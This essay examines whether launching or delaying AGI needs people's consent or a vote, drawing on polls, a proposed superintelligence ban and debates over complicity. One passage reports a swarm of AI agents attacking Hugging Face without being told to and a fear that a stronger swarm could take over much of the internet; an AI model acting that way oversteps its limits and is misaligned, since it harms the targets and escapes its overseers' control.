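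A defender of the comparison could reply that patients can't always refuse treatment even in ordinary medicine. According to the encyclopedia, consent is required only when there is no severe danger to third parties, and a person with a dangerous infectious disease may have to accept treatment. The patients with sprained ankles might likewise endanger the heart patients by refusing. But the infectious patient is the source of the danger to others, and the heart patients are in danger from their own disease. The man with the sprained ankle is only declining to risk his life for their cure, which patients may normally do, just as they may stay out of a drug trial even if other people need the drug.

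The philosopher Gerald Dworkin explained why patients should control what doctors do to them: if an architect ignores his wishes, he can move house, but "I cannot move from my body." People can't move out of the world either, which helps explain why they resent the idea of others deciding about AGI on their behalf. But this can't justify giving each person the final say over AGI, as it does over their own body, because everyone lives in the same world.

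AGI would also reverse the usual order of medical choices. After a successful launch, people could presumably refuse a particular treatment for ageing, as they can refuse a vaccine now. Many people would welcome such treatment, but nobody could have refused the risk of the launch, including the many who would have wanted to.

### Nobody consented to a delay either

The dying man has a strong argument in reply: if risking the healthy man's life requires the healthy man's consent, keeping a cure from the dying man should require his. No government that delayed AGI would first ask everyone who might die waiting, and they can't opt out of the delay, just as other people can't opt out of the launch. Requiring everyone's consent for either choice would forbid both, yet one of them has to happen.

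The best argument against requiring unanimous consent for everything that affects everyone is that delaying AGI would require it too. Anyone who thinks a launch needs consent but a delay doesn't must explain the difference.

The usual explanation is that harming people is worse than allowing harm to come to them. Most people think a surgeon may not kill one patient for her organs, even if five others will die without them. A failed launch would kill a healthy girl who would otherwise have lived, while a delay would leave the dying man with an illness he already had. We also tend to need people's permission to do things to them, but not to leave them alone. A surgeon needs a patient's consent to operate on her, but not to go on holiday, even if she might die before he gets back.

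A company that decides not to launch its AGI is like the surgeon on holiday, but a government that bans the launch stops a rescuer who is willing to act. If somebody locked the surgeon in a cupboard during an emergency and the patient died, we would say that person had done more than allow her death. The distinction between doing and allowing is therefore a much better defence of a voluntary pause than of a ban.

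Blocking a rescue is sometimes justified, even without the consent of the person being rescued. Suppose an ambulance driver wants to take a shortcut through a crowded market. A police officer can stop him, even if his patient dies as a result, because the shortcut would put the lives of shoppers at risk without their consent. But she needs good reason to think the market is crowded. If it were nearly empty, and the chance of hitting anyone were one in a million, she would bear serious blame if the patient died. A ban on AGI can be justified in the same way, but only if the danger is real and large.

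Some philosophers hold that a death is equally bad whether we cause it or allow it. They can treat launching AGI and delaying it alike, by comparing the expected deaths from each. But consent then matters little in its own right for either choice, so they can't also object that people haven't consented to the delay.

The dying man might say instead that a delay takes away something that is his, but this is hard to maintain while AGI doesn't exist. Even when a cure exists, wanting it badly doesn't give a person a right to it. The encyclopedia mentions patients on an organ waiting list, who may sincerely demand the next heart and still have to wait their turn. If every engineer at an AI company resigned tomorrow, the dying man might despair, but it is doubtful that they would have wronged him, because he has no claim on them to build AGI for him.

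Still, people can be wronged when someone blocks a thing that doesn't exist yet. If a vandal burned down a laboratory a week before it finished a safe new drug, the patients waiting for the drug could rightly feel that he had wronged them as well as the owners. They had a claim against wrongful interference with people who were about to help them. The dying man has the same kind of claim against anyone who would ban AGI, but only if the company was entitled to launch it. If the launch would put too much risk on others, stopping it isn't wrongful interference.

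The lack of consent is a more serious objection to launching AGI than to delaying it, but it doesn't rule out a launch, and it still counts against a delay. The people who will die waiting are owed a justification, and "we did nothing to you" is a weak one if a government has forbidden their cure. The government would have to show them evidence of the danger and use the time to reduce it. They would have good reason to complain if nobody used the delay for safety research.

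### People whom nobody can ask

Roughly two billion people are under 15, so even if every adult agreed to AGI, about a quarter of humanity would have given no valid consent. Parents can agree to an operation on a child, but they are supposed to decide for the child's sake. A father who wants AGI because of his own Parkinson's disease has a conflict of interest when he speaks for his daughter. So does a mother who opposes AGI because she dreads an unfamiliar world, if her daughter has an illness it might cure. A child with leukaemia and her healthy classmate may have opposite interests, so anyone on either side who appeals to "the children" needs to specify which children they mean.

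Asking what future people would consent to is even more confusing. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, argues that the debate over whether future generations consent to inheritable genetic changes is "mired in philosophical confusion", and that informed consent gives no reason to restrict such changes. Most bioethicists base the requirement for informed consent on individual autonomy, and people who don't exist have made no choices for anyone to override. If AGI killed everyone, future people would never exist to object. If it went well, people who grew up afterwards could not have agreed to it, just as nobody alive today could have agreed to the invention of farming.

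People who are not yet born can't consent to AGI, but we can still take their interests into account. For example, we know it would be wrong to poison a well that a child born next year will drink from.

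## Public approval in place of individual consent

A government can protect unborn people without their permission, and it often makes decisions for living people who disagree with it. Most of those who disagree accept its decisions if they had a fair chance to vote. So perhaps humanity could approve or reject AGI by a vote, even though eight billion people will never all agree.

Suppose a town of 1,000 people votes 600 to 400 to build a dam in the hills above it. The dam will end the town's droughts, but it has a small chance of bursting and drowning everyone. If the dam had needed each person's consent, one refusal would have stopped it. The vote lets the town build it over the objections of 400 people. They can't complain that the mayor decided alone, because they had the same say as everyone else. They can also try to win the next vote.

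But the 400 still haven't consented to the dam, and the majority can't give up their complaints for them. The vote also doesn't make the dam safe, so the town still has to show the 400 that the risk is reasonable. The LessWrong writer who complained that nobody was asking permission for AGI would have less to complain about after a world vote, even if he lost. He could still think the majority had made a terrible mistake, and if it led to extinction, he couldn't reverse it in a later vote.

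### Who should have a vote

Suppose a town votes to build a dam. A village downstream would also flood if the dam burst, but nobody there had a vote. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin defends a very broad version of this principle in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He starts from the problem that a group can't vote on who its voters are until it has settled who may take part in that vote.

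The principle offers a solution, but "affected" must be defined carefully. The village should have a vote if the town approves the dam, but seems not to need one if the town rejects it, because the village is then never in danger. Nobody could therefore know who was entitled to vote until the vote was over. Goodin avoids this problem by including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, and he accepts that this could give nearly everybody in the world a vote on nearly everything.

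Giving everyone in the world a vote seems about right for AGI, because either a launch or a ban could decide whether a farmer in Malawi lives or dies. It is hard to believe that everyone should also vote on a town's parking charges. Some philosophers would instead give votes only to people who have to obey the decision. A launch in California would place the farmer under no new law, so on this view she would have no vote, even though the launch could kill her.

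In practice, a few countries are likely to decide whether AGI is launched. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, but if they elected a government that let a company launch AGI, they would expose the other 96% to the risk. Voting for a ban would not protect anyone for long, since Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

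Their draft treaty tries to solve this by putting the United States and China in charge of an executive council, which other powerful states could join later. They want few decision-makers so that the council can respond quickly. The two countries have about 21% of the world's people, and the Chinese government doesn't face free elections. Such a council might well keep everyone safe, but under the all-affected principle the other 79% should have a say too.

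### What a majority may not do

A majority may put everyone at some risk, but even a vote of everyone affected doesn't entitle it to pick out innocent people to kill. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground, partly because the state would be treating innocent passengers as a mere means of saving others. Yet Germany has no general speed limit on its motorways, and few people think this violates the rights of those who will die in crashes.

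Launching an AGI that might kill everyone is more like the motorway case, though the risk could be far larger and the benefits less fairly shared.

The dying man might say that a ban violates his right to life. In 2007 an American federal appeals court rejected a similar claim, holding that terminally ill patients have no constitutional right to drugs that have passed only the first safety trials. A court can't settle the moral question, but if he has no right to a drug that mainly endangers him, he can hardly have a right to a technology that endangers everybody.

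Voters in a democracy must be able to change their minds at a later election, and the German constitution forbids even the largest majority to abolish democracy. If AGI could permanently take power from people, their votes might have no effect after they approved its launch. A "permanent" ban would be easier to undo because a later parliament could repeal it, but the repeal would not help people who had already died waiting for AGI.

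### Two proposed standards

Haggstrom thinks it is reasonable to require consent from "a solid majority of the world's population", but not from everyone, before anyone builds superintelligence. His proposal amounts to collective approval rather than individual consent.

If a solid majority means 60% and children are counted in the world's population, 4.9 billion people would have to say yes. Only about 6.2 billion people are 15 or over, so 79% of them would have to agree. Counting only voters is more realistic, but with a 60% turnout, a 60% yes vote would come from just 36% of those entitled to vote.

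The organisers would also have to decide whether a majority of people is enough. India and China together have about 35% of the world's population, so a proposal could pass even if nearly all of Africa voted against it. Switzerland changes its constitution only if a majority of voters approve, both nationally and in most cantons. A world vote could likewise require a majority in most countries.

Nobody keeps the electoral roll that a world vote would need. A poll would be much cheaper than a vote, and a random sample of 10,000 people could measure world opinion to within about one percentage point if they all answered honestly. People in some countries might be afraid to, and many would be hearing about AGI for the first time from the interviewer. A citizens' assembly handles this unfamiliarity better, because its members, who are chosen by lottery, question experts before they decide. In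 2021 a Global Assembly of 100 people did something similar for climate change. Such an assembly could also ask for other options, which would meet Hansson's complaint about finished proposals.

Tens of thousands of people signed the Statement on Superintelligence in late 2025. Scher and colleagues report that it calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this will be safe and controllable, and also "strong public buy-in". The prohibition would therefore stay in place if most scientists expected superintelligence to kill people or if the public didn't want it. This division of labour is sensible because scientists know more than other people about how likely a disaster is, but have no special authority on how much risk a longer life is worth.

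An international panel could report on the scientific consensus, as one does for climate change. It would have to decide whether to include scientists at AI companies, who know the systems well but may have a lot of money at stake. "Safely" also needs a numerical threshold, because experts who all put the risk at 1% might still disagree about whether that is safe. "Strong public buy-in" is even vaguer, because a company could cite a favourable poll in one country while its opponents cited an unfavourable one in another.

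Either standard could turn into a permanent ban. If a launch needs a world vote and no institution can hold one, the launch can never go ahead, whatever people want. A high threshold could have the same effect. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes a survey by the polling firm Blue Rose Research in which 45% of Americans wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist. If those people never changed their minds, American support could not rise above 55%.

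They might change their minds if they saw good evidence of safety. But the dying man can still ask why a launch should need a solid majority when a ban needs none. A ban that lapsed every few years unless voters renewed it would be fairer to him, because the delay would then need approval too.

People who dislike these standards also point out that nobody held a vote on railways, antibiotics or the internet. One exception was Austria's first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf, which was ready to open in 1978 but never did because 50.5% of voters rejected it. Neighbouring countries ran reactors anyway, so Austrians gave up the electricity and still lived with some of the danger. Precedent is a weak argument here, because antibiotics could not have killed everyone. The hydrogen bomb could have killed a great many people, but few people would call the way it was approved a good model.

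### What people say they want

The polling company Public First surveyed more than 2,000 adults in each of six countries for Politico on 13–15 September 2026: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Respondents could say that AI is already good enough and developers should pause to reduce the risks, or that development should continue because of the significant benefits. Irtafax, a Ukrainian-language news site, reports that between 45% and 51% chose the pause and between 31% and 40% chose to continue, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Support for a pause was highest in the United Kingdom and lowest in Germany, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. Neither choice had a solid majority in any country, so if a pause needed one too, the public would have approved neither.

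Fear of AI doesn't always lead people to support a pause. In Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité*, 62.3% of French respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but only 48.3% wanted a pause, so at least 14% saw such a risk and didn't choose a pause. Some of them may have been unsure, and others may have thought the benefits were worth the risk.

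The results of American polls depend a lot on how the question is worded. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a survey of 1,001 registered voters, and The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* covers the 2025 Axios Harris poll. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. Common Dreams reports that Data for Progress, a left-leaning firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill in Congress. Blue Rose surveyed just over 2,000 adults. The Public First figure covers only the American part of its poll and comes from The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

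| Pollster and date | The cautious answer | Americans who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully, rather than rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | about 80% |
| Axios Harris, May 2025 | Get AI right, even if progress is slower | 77% |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | 68% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
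| Blue Rose, November 2026 | Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Public First, September 2026 | AI is good enough, so pause | 48% |
| Blue Rose, November 2026 | No superintelligent AI agents should exist | 45% |

Almost everyone wants companies to get AI right, but fewer people agree when caution means giving something up. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September 2026, in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but very few wanted to stop it. Two months later, 58% told Blue Rose that they would push the button. Opinion may have hardened in between, or people may have thought the button would let them keep the AI they already use.

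Blue Rose also asked about the futures that AI companies describe as success. A world without work appealed to 20% of respondents, while 65% opposed it, and 59% didn't want to live in a world run by superintelligent AI. Teslo infers that companies are asking the public to accept a risk of extinction for a future that most people don't want.

This inference may be hasty, because people can dislike a world without work and still want the medical advances. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* describes a late 2025 YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans, which Anthropic paid for. When asked for their three biggest hopes for AI, 48% chose curing diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's, the most common choice. Many of them would probably like the cures without the other changes that would come with them.

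Hoping for cures is also different from hoping for a very long life. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans in 2013 whether they would have treatments to slow ageing and live to at least 120, 56% said no and 38% said yes, though 68% thought most other people would say yes. Pollsters seem not to have asked a representative sample to weigh a longer life against the probability of catastrophe. On the web page *should we build asi*, Kruger imagines a world vote on that choice, with a 90% chance that superintelligence would cure all diseases and let people live as long as they want, and a 10% chance that it would kill everyone. This question is clearer than whether AI is moving too fast, but it gives odds that no expert knows and doesn't let people wait for better ones.

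If people answered these polls based on how long they expected to live, older people should be the most in favor of fast AI development. There is a little evidence of this. In the AP-NORC poll, 70% of people under 30 thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 60% of those aged 60 or over, according to *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026). The Fox News poll had a gap in the same direction. But in the Axios Harris poll, 91% of baby boomers preferred slower progress, compared with 74% of Generation Z, and CBS News reports that views didn't closely follow age. The ten-point age gap in the AP-NORC poll is also less than half the 22-point gap between Democrats and Republicans. And young people might want AI to slow down for a reason unrelated to cures, since they have more of their careers ahead of them.

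Choosing "pause" or "continue" in an online survey doesn't amount to refusing AGI or giving anyone permission to risk one's life. Respondents know that their answers decide nothing. They may also have been thinking about their jobs, and may never have heard how widely estimates of the danger vary.

These polls also leave out most of humanity. The six countries in the Politico survey are all rich and have about 8% of the world's people. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of people in China thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. The question was about products, not AGI, but the answers suggest that a world majority might want something quite different from an American one. Still, the polls are good evidence against any company or politician who claims that the public in these six countries is eager to hurry.

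### The Sanders–Casar bill

In early September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety rules. Data for Progress polled voters soon afterwards and found 68% in favour and 25% against. Among Republicans, 63% were in favour.

Congress has since received a somewhat different bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's first summary, defined superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which would ban AGI too. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the version before Congress covers AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. Few of the voters polled can have had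 either definition in mind.

Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate on 23 September, and Casar introduced it in the House a day later. The pause in the House version would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass. Both versions were still in committee in November.

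*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate that month. Bills that haven't passed lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to introduce theirs again in January. President Trump opposes the ban, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If everyone voted and every Democrat supported the bill, an override would still need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

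More than half of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, so supporters could call the election a mandate. But Landes describes about 45 local ballot measures on data centres in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*, and voters in those contests worried mainly about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. A man who voted against a data centre because of the noise may still want AGI to be built in the hope that it will cure his wife.

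## From hoping to acting

Hoping for something doesn't oblige anyone to help bring it about. A man who hopes AGI will cure his wife can vote against a data centre because of the noise without betraying that hope. But if he knows that AGI might also kill his neighbours, he ought to want that risk to be as small as possible, and he can't resent them for asking why he wants AGI. If he also does something to bring AGI closer, he has to justify that as well.

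### Four people with the same hope

Suppose four people hope for AGI by 2030 and would accept the same risk to get it. An 80-year-old woman with a failing heart only hopes. A voter opposes a pause. An engineer helps build the system, and an executive at her company decides whether to release it.

The woman of 80 puts nobody in danger, so anyone who criticises her can criticise only the wish itself.

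Suppose the voter has a one-in-ten-million chance of blocking a year's pause. If the pause would have cut the probability of catastrophe by two percentage points, it would have saved a net 102 million people, so his vote causes about ten deaths on average. If it would have cut the probability by only 0.1 points, more people would have died waiting than the pause would have saved, so his vote saves about five lives on average. He can say that his opponents have a vote too, but in either case he should try to find out how much good the pause would do, and not vote on the state of his own health alone.

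The engineer could say that her share of the work is tiny and that the company would replace her within a month. The philosopher Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that this is no excuse. He discusses the firebombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that hardly any crew made a difference to the result. If people were accountable only for the difference they made, almost nobody in those crews would be accountable for the bombing. Kutz thinks people are accountable for what they do together if each intends to play a part in it, even if the outcome would have been the same without any one of them.

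On this view, the engineer shares responsibility for whatever the company does with her work. That is a serious charge only if the company is wrong to impose the risk. The cook in the company canteen intends to make lunch and is barely involved. A safety researcher is a harder case. She wants the system to be less dangerous, but the company needs her work to launch it, so she probably takes part too, though with a better reason than most.

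Investors differ in a similar way. People who buy newly issued shares give the company money to build with. A headline on The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) puts Anthropic's November stock market offering at $81 billion. A teacher whose pension fund later buys some of those shares from another investor contributes almost nothing and may not know that she owns them, but she still profits if the company does well.

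In *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Daniel Butt argues that people who gain from a wrong they didn't commit can owe something to its victims if the victims are still worse off. He reasons that someone who sincerely condemns a wrong should want its effects undone, which is hard to reconcile with keeping the gains. So if the teacher thinks AI companies wrong everyone by gambling with their lives, she has a reason to give up what she has gained. Critics reply that an innocent person who happens to gain owes the victims no more than anyone else who is equally able to help.

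Butt's argument could also apply to the woman of 80. Suppose a company launches AGI recklessly, the gamble succeeds, and she is cured. Refusing the treatment would help nobody. But a farmer in Malawi who faced the same risk and can't get the treatment has a fair claim on the people who benefited, including the woman. If she had hoped for a launch whatever the risk, she also can't say that she condemned it.

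The executive decides whether to release the engineer's work, which endangers the public only if she does. She also probably knows more about the test results than any voter or patient. She and the engineer may both be accountable, but it would be odd to blame them equally.

People who hope that AGI never comes can act on it in much the same ways:

| | Hopes for AGI by 2030 | Hopes AGI never comes | What this adds to the hope |
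|---|---|---|---|
| Only hopes | A patient who wants a cure | A man of 30 who fears extinction | No danger to anyone |
| Votes | Against a pause | For a permanent ban | A tiny chance of deciding the policy |
| Works or pays | An engineer or investor at an AI company | An employee or donor of a campaign for a ban | An intended part in what the group does |
| Decides | An executive who can release AGI | A minister who can forbid it | Control, and a duty to know the evidence |

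If a ban turned out to be unjustified because the danger was tiny and the cures were real, the campaign's staff would share responsibility for the patients who died waiting. Healthy people who had felt safer under the ban might also owe those patients something, perhaps much more funding for ordinary medical research. But campaigners must persuade a government before they affect anybody, whereas a company may be able to launch AGI without persuading anyone outside it.

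### How a wish can distort belief

Someone who wants AGI soon has a motive to think it safe, because then she can want it with a clear conscience. Someone who dreads AGI has a motive to think that it is far off or that the engineers are certain to fail. A campaigner who has warned about extinction for ten years has a motive to think it likely, since otherwise he has wasted that time.

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues, reports one of the best experiments on this kind of bias. Pairs of students read the evidence from a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist wanted $100,000. One student in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the defendant. Before they negotiated, both guessed what a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy. When students learned their roles before reading the evidence, the motorcyclists'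 guesses averaged $18,555 higher than the defendants', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles afterwards, the gap was $6,936, and 6% of pairs failed to settle.

The researchers randomly assigned whether students learned their roles before or after reading, so having a side while reading must have caused most of the gap. An engineer who accepts shares in an AI company and then reads about the risk is like a student who already knows her role. It would be better for the engineer to read about the risk before accepting the shares.

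Fear can also make people see what they would like to see. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (2024), Jan Engelmann and colleagues asked volunteers to identify visual patterns, some of which could bring an electric shock. The volunteers were worse at recognising the patterns linked to a shock, especially when the patterns were ambiguous, and larger rewards for accuracy didn't significantly help. Evidence about the danger of AGI is also highly ambiguous, so people who fear AGI may be prone to the same error.

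Other psychologists have had trouble finding the effect. Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu called their 1995 paper *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*. Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl reviewed the experiments in 2007 and found the clearest evidence in games where people predict whether they will draw a marked card from a deck. People predict the marked card more often when it wins them something. The review found much less evidence that wanting an outcome makes people think it more probable in other settings. So we can't assume that a hopeful forecast is biased.

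There has been one direct test of whether people predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared 95 predicted dates for human-level AI with the dates when the forecasters could expect to die. Only 12 of the predictions (13%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, which is good evidence against a strong tendency to choose the last date that would save them. But over a third of the forecasters expected AI 15 to 25 years after they wrote, which is suspicious for another reason. AI arriving that soon is an exciting prospect, yet nobody can check the prediction for years.

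Armstrong and Sotala tested only predicted dates, and they didn't ask the forecasters what they wanted. Nobody seems to have randomly given some people a stake in AGI and then compared how dangerous they and a control group think it is.

Money doesn't seem to make everyone at AI companies think their work is safe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). His colleague Samuel Marks said that more senior employees tend to be more worried. Some critics say that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful and raise their valuations. If a financial stake can explain both low and high estimates, knowing that someone has a stake tells us little about whether their estimate is right.

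A wish could also distort what people believe about their rivals. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, described what sometimes seemed to him "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. An engineer who wants to keep building may find it easier to believe that everyone else is reckless than that her own system is safe.

### Why a preferred date doesn't settle the policy

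Even someone with perfectly unbiased beliefs can't choose a date for AGI. Bostrom treats the launch as a single event to keep his models simple, but he says superintelligence might arrive through many smaller advances spread across the economy. In that case, no one person would control the timing. A voter who wants AGI in 2030 can only support a law, a budget or a treaty, and any of these may move the date in an unexpected direction.

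Suppose that AGI would arrive in 2032 if nobody slowed down and in 2034 after a two-year pause. Suppose also that the chance of an accident that frightens governments into a 20-year ban is 30% without the pause and 5% with it. The average delay is then six years without the pause and three years with it, so someone who wants AGI early should support the pause. Even the woman of 80, who can expect to live nine more years, is no worse off with the pause. If we use Bostrom's constant death rate and leave aside the risk from AGI itself, she has about a 39% chance of living to see AGI with the pause and 38% without it.

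The man of 30 may have to oppose a pause for similar reasons. Bostrom fears that a badly run pause could drive the work into secret programmes. If that happened, the man might get AGI that was both more dangerous and harder to ban.

Hurrying can also backfire. It leaves less time for testing, and a company that pulls ahead gives its rivals a reason to speed up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, admits that being ahead accelerates the whole field (Amodei, 2026). Supporters of haste and opponents of AGI should therefore both count the harms of hurrying as well as those of bad pauses.

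People who want a delay may also fail to get one, however senior they are. After Amodei called for slower progress in September, President Trump rejected the idea and China's Global Times attacked it as an attempt to hold China back, as Alberto describes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

### Builders who say they want it slower

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. The number later passed 1,300. The signatories wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They were asking for preparation, as Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able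 to Pace the Frontier*, and didn't yet ask anyone to slow down. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague.

Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when AI models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for safety research. But he wanted companies to keep training models, and in November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

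According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in early September that no company had solved the safety problems well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Nine days earlier, OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026). Because Pachocki wrote "for much longer", his statement is compatible with that training run, but only narrowly.

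Coxon resigned from Anthropic two months before his first shares were due to vest. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and four months at Anthropic, and he accused both of racing towards superintelligence that could improve itself. Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon's warning and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe, but stayed at the company.

Wishing for AGI to be delayed can be consistent with continuing to build it. A fisherman on an overfished coast may want a quota and keep fishing until there is one, because others would catch any fish he left. Similarly, an AI company can want the whole industry to slow down without wanting to slow down alone.

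But people use this defence to make two claims. The first is that the company makes no difference, because others would build AGI anyway. This is a strange claim for a leading company to make about itself, and on Kutz's account it doesn't remove the company's responsibility, since the crews over Dresden could have said the same.

The other claim, which Amodei argues for, is that the company makes AGI safer by taking part. He says that when people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. He calls the result a "race to the top". Kutz's argument doesn't count against this claim, because Amodei claims that taking part makes a difference for the better.

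Whether he is right depends on how much the company also speeds up AGI development. Suppose that AGI would carry a 20% risk if Anthropic didn't exist. Anthropic brings the launch forward by a year, and the lost year of safety research would have cut the risk by two points, so the risk is now 22%. Its example would then have to reduce the risk across the industry by about a tenth to leave everyone no worse off. Nobody has measured how much Anthropic speeds up AGI or how much its example reduces the risk.

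Coxon objects that competitive pressure may undermine good safety work. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its rivals, but that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. He also thinks private companies shouldn't make this decision alone, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He urged other researchers not to put their heads down because "it's happening anyway". AGI may be happening partly because so many engineers believe it will happen anyway. A single resignation may change nothing, but it would be hard to replace 1,300 engineers who together refused to work at full speed.

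In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi asks Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if everyone relevant joined it, which is a good way to find out what a developer wants. If Amodei said yes, his main reason for building would be that others won't stop. If he said no, he would want AGI built fairly soon even if nobody were racing, and he would need to defend that on its merits. Amodei's November essay suggests he would say no, since he cites AI's great benefits and his belief that people can build it safely, as well as the danger of authoritarian states getting there first. That position is consistent, but it makes "others would build it anyway" only part of his case.

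### Three checks on a hope

One way to check a hope is to ask whether you would keep it if you swapped risks and benefits with someone else. If AGI would add 20 years to everyone's life, a launch at a 40% risk would be a good bet for the woman of 80 but a bad one for the man of 30 or a girl of five. Her hope for it and his hope against it would both fail the check. At a 10% risk all three would gain, so a hope for AGI would pass.

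Failing this check shows how much of a person's hope comes from their own position. It doesn't show that the hope is wrong, because people may care somewhat more about their own lives than about other people's. An executive should also imagine swapping places with the farmer in Malawi, who would get no shares or fame, and possibly no medicine.

Another check is whether evidence of danger would weaken the hope. Amodei's wish for speed did weaken somewhat after events that he names. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. Zvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he would notice this in time. The lawsuit experiment strengthens the complaint, because the promise relies on the judgement of people who already have a side. The promise would be more convincing if Anthropic said in advance which test results would make it stop and let outsiders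 decide whether those results had occurred.

The man of 30 should likewise say what evidence of safety would make him stop hoping for a ban. If he can't think of any, his hope doesn't rest on his estimate of the danger. A patient who doesn't affect anyone's decision has much less need to study the evidence, though she can still ask herself what risk would be too high.

The last check is whether you could state the hope openly to the people at risk. The woman of 80 could try telling her granddaughter, "I want AGI by 2028, even if there is a one-in-ten chance that it kills you." Some people would find, on trying to say this, that they didn't want it that much. Companies that sell shares to the public face a version of this check, because American law makes them tell investors about serious risks. Amodei has been open about his own stake. He writes that his father died of a disease that became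 curable a few years later, and that he survived a cancer that doctors couldn't have treated fifty years ago. Readers can take this into account when he says how fast AI should go. Coxon claims that many other executives and senior researchers express fears in private that they tone down for the press, which would mean that they fail this check.

People can fail this check without having done anything wrong. A daughter worn out by caring for her mother may be ashamed of a wish that most people would forgive. Shameless people can pass it easily. But saying something aloud lets other people respond. In November, Coxon told an audience at Stanford that he was keeping his remaining OpenAI shares, which he called "blood money", because he liked money, The Standard reports. People ridiculed him online, and within days he promised to give the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations.
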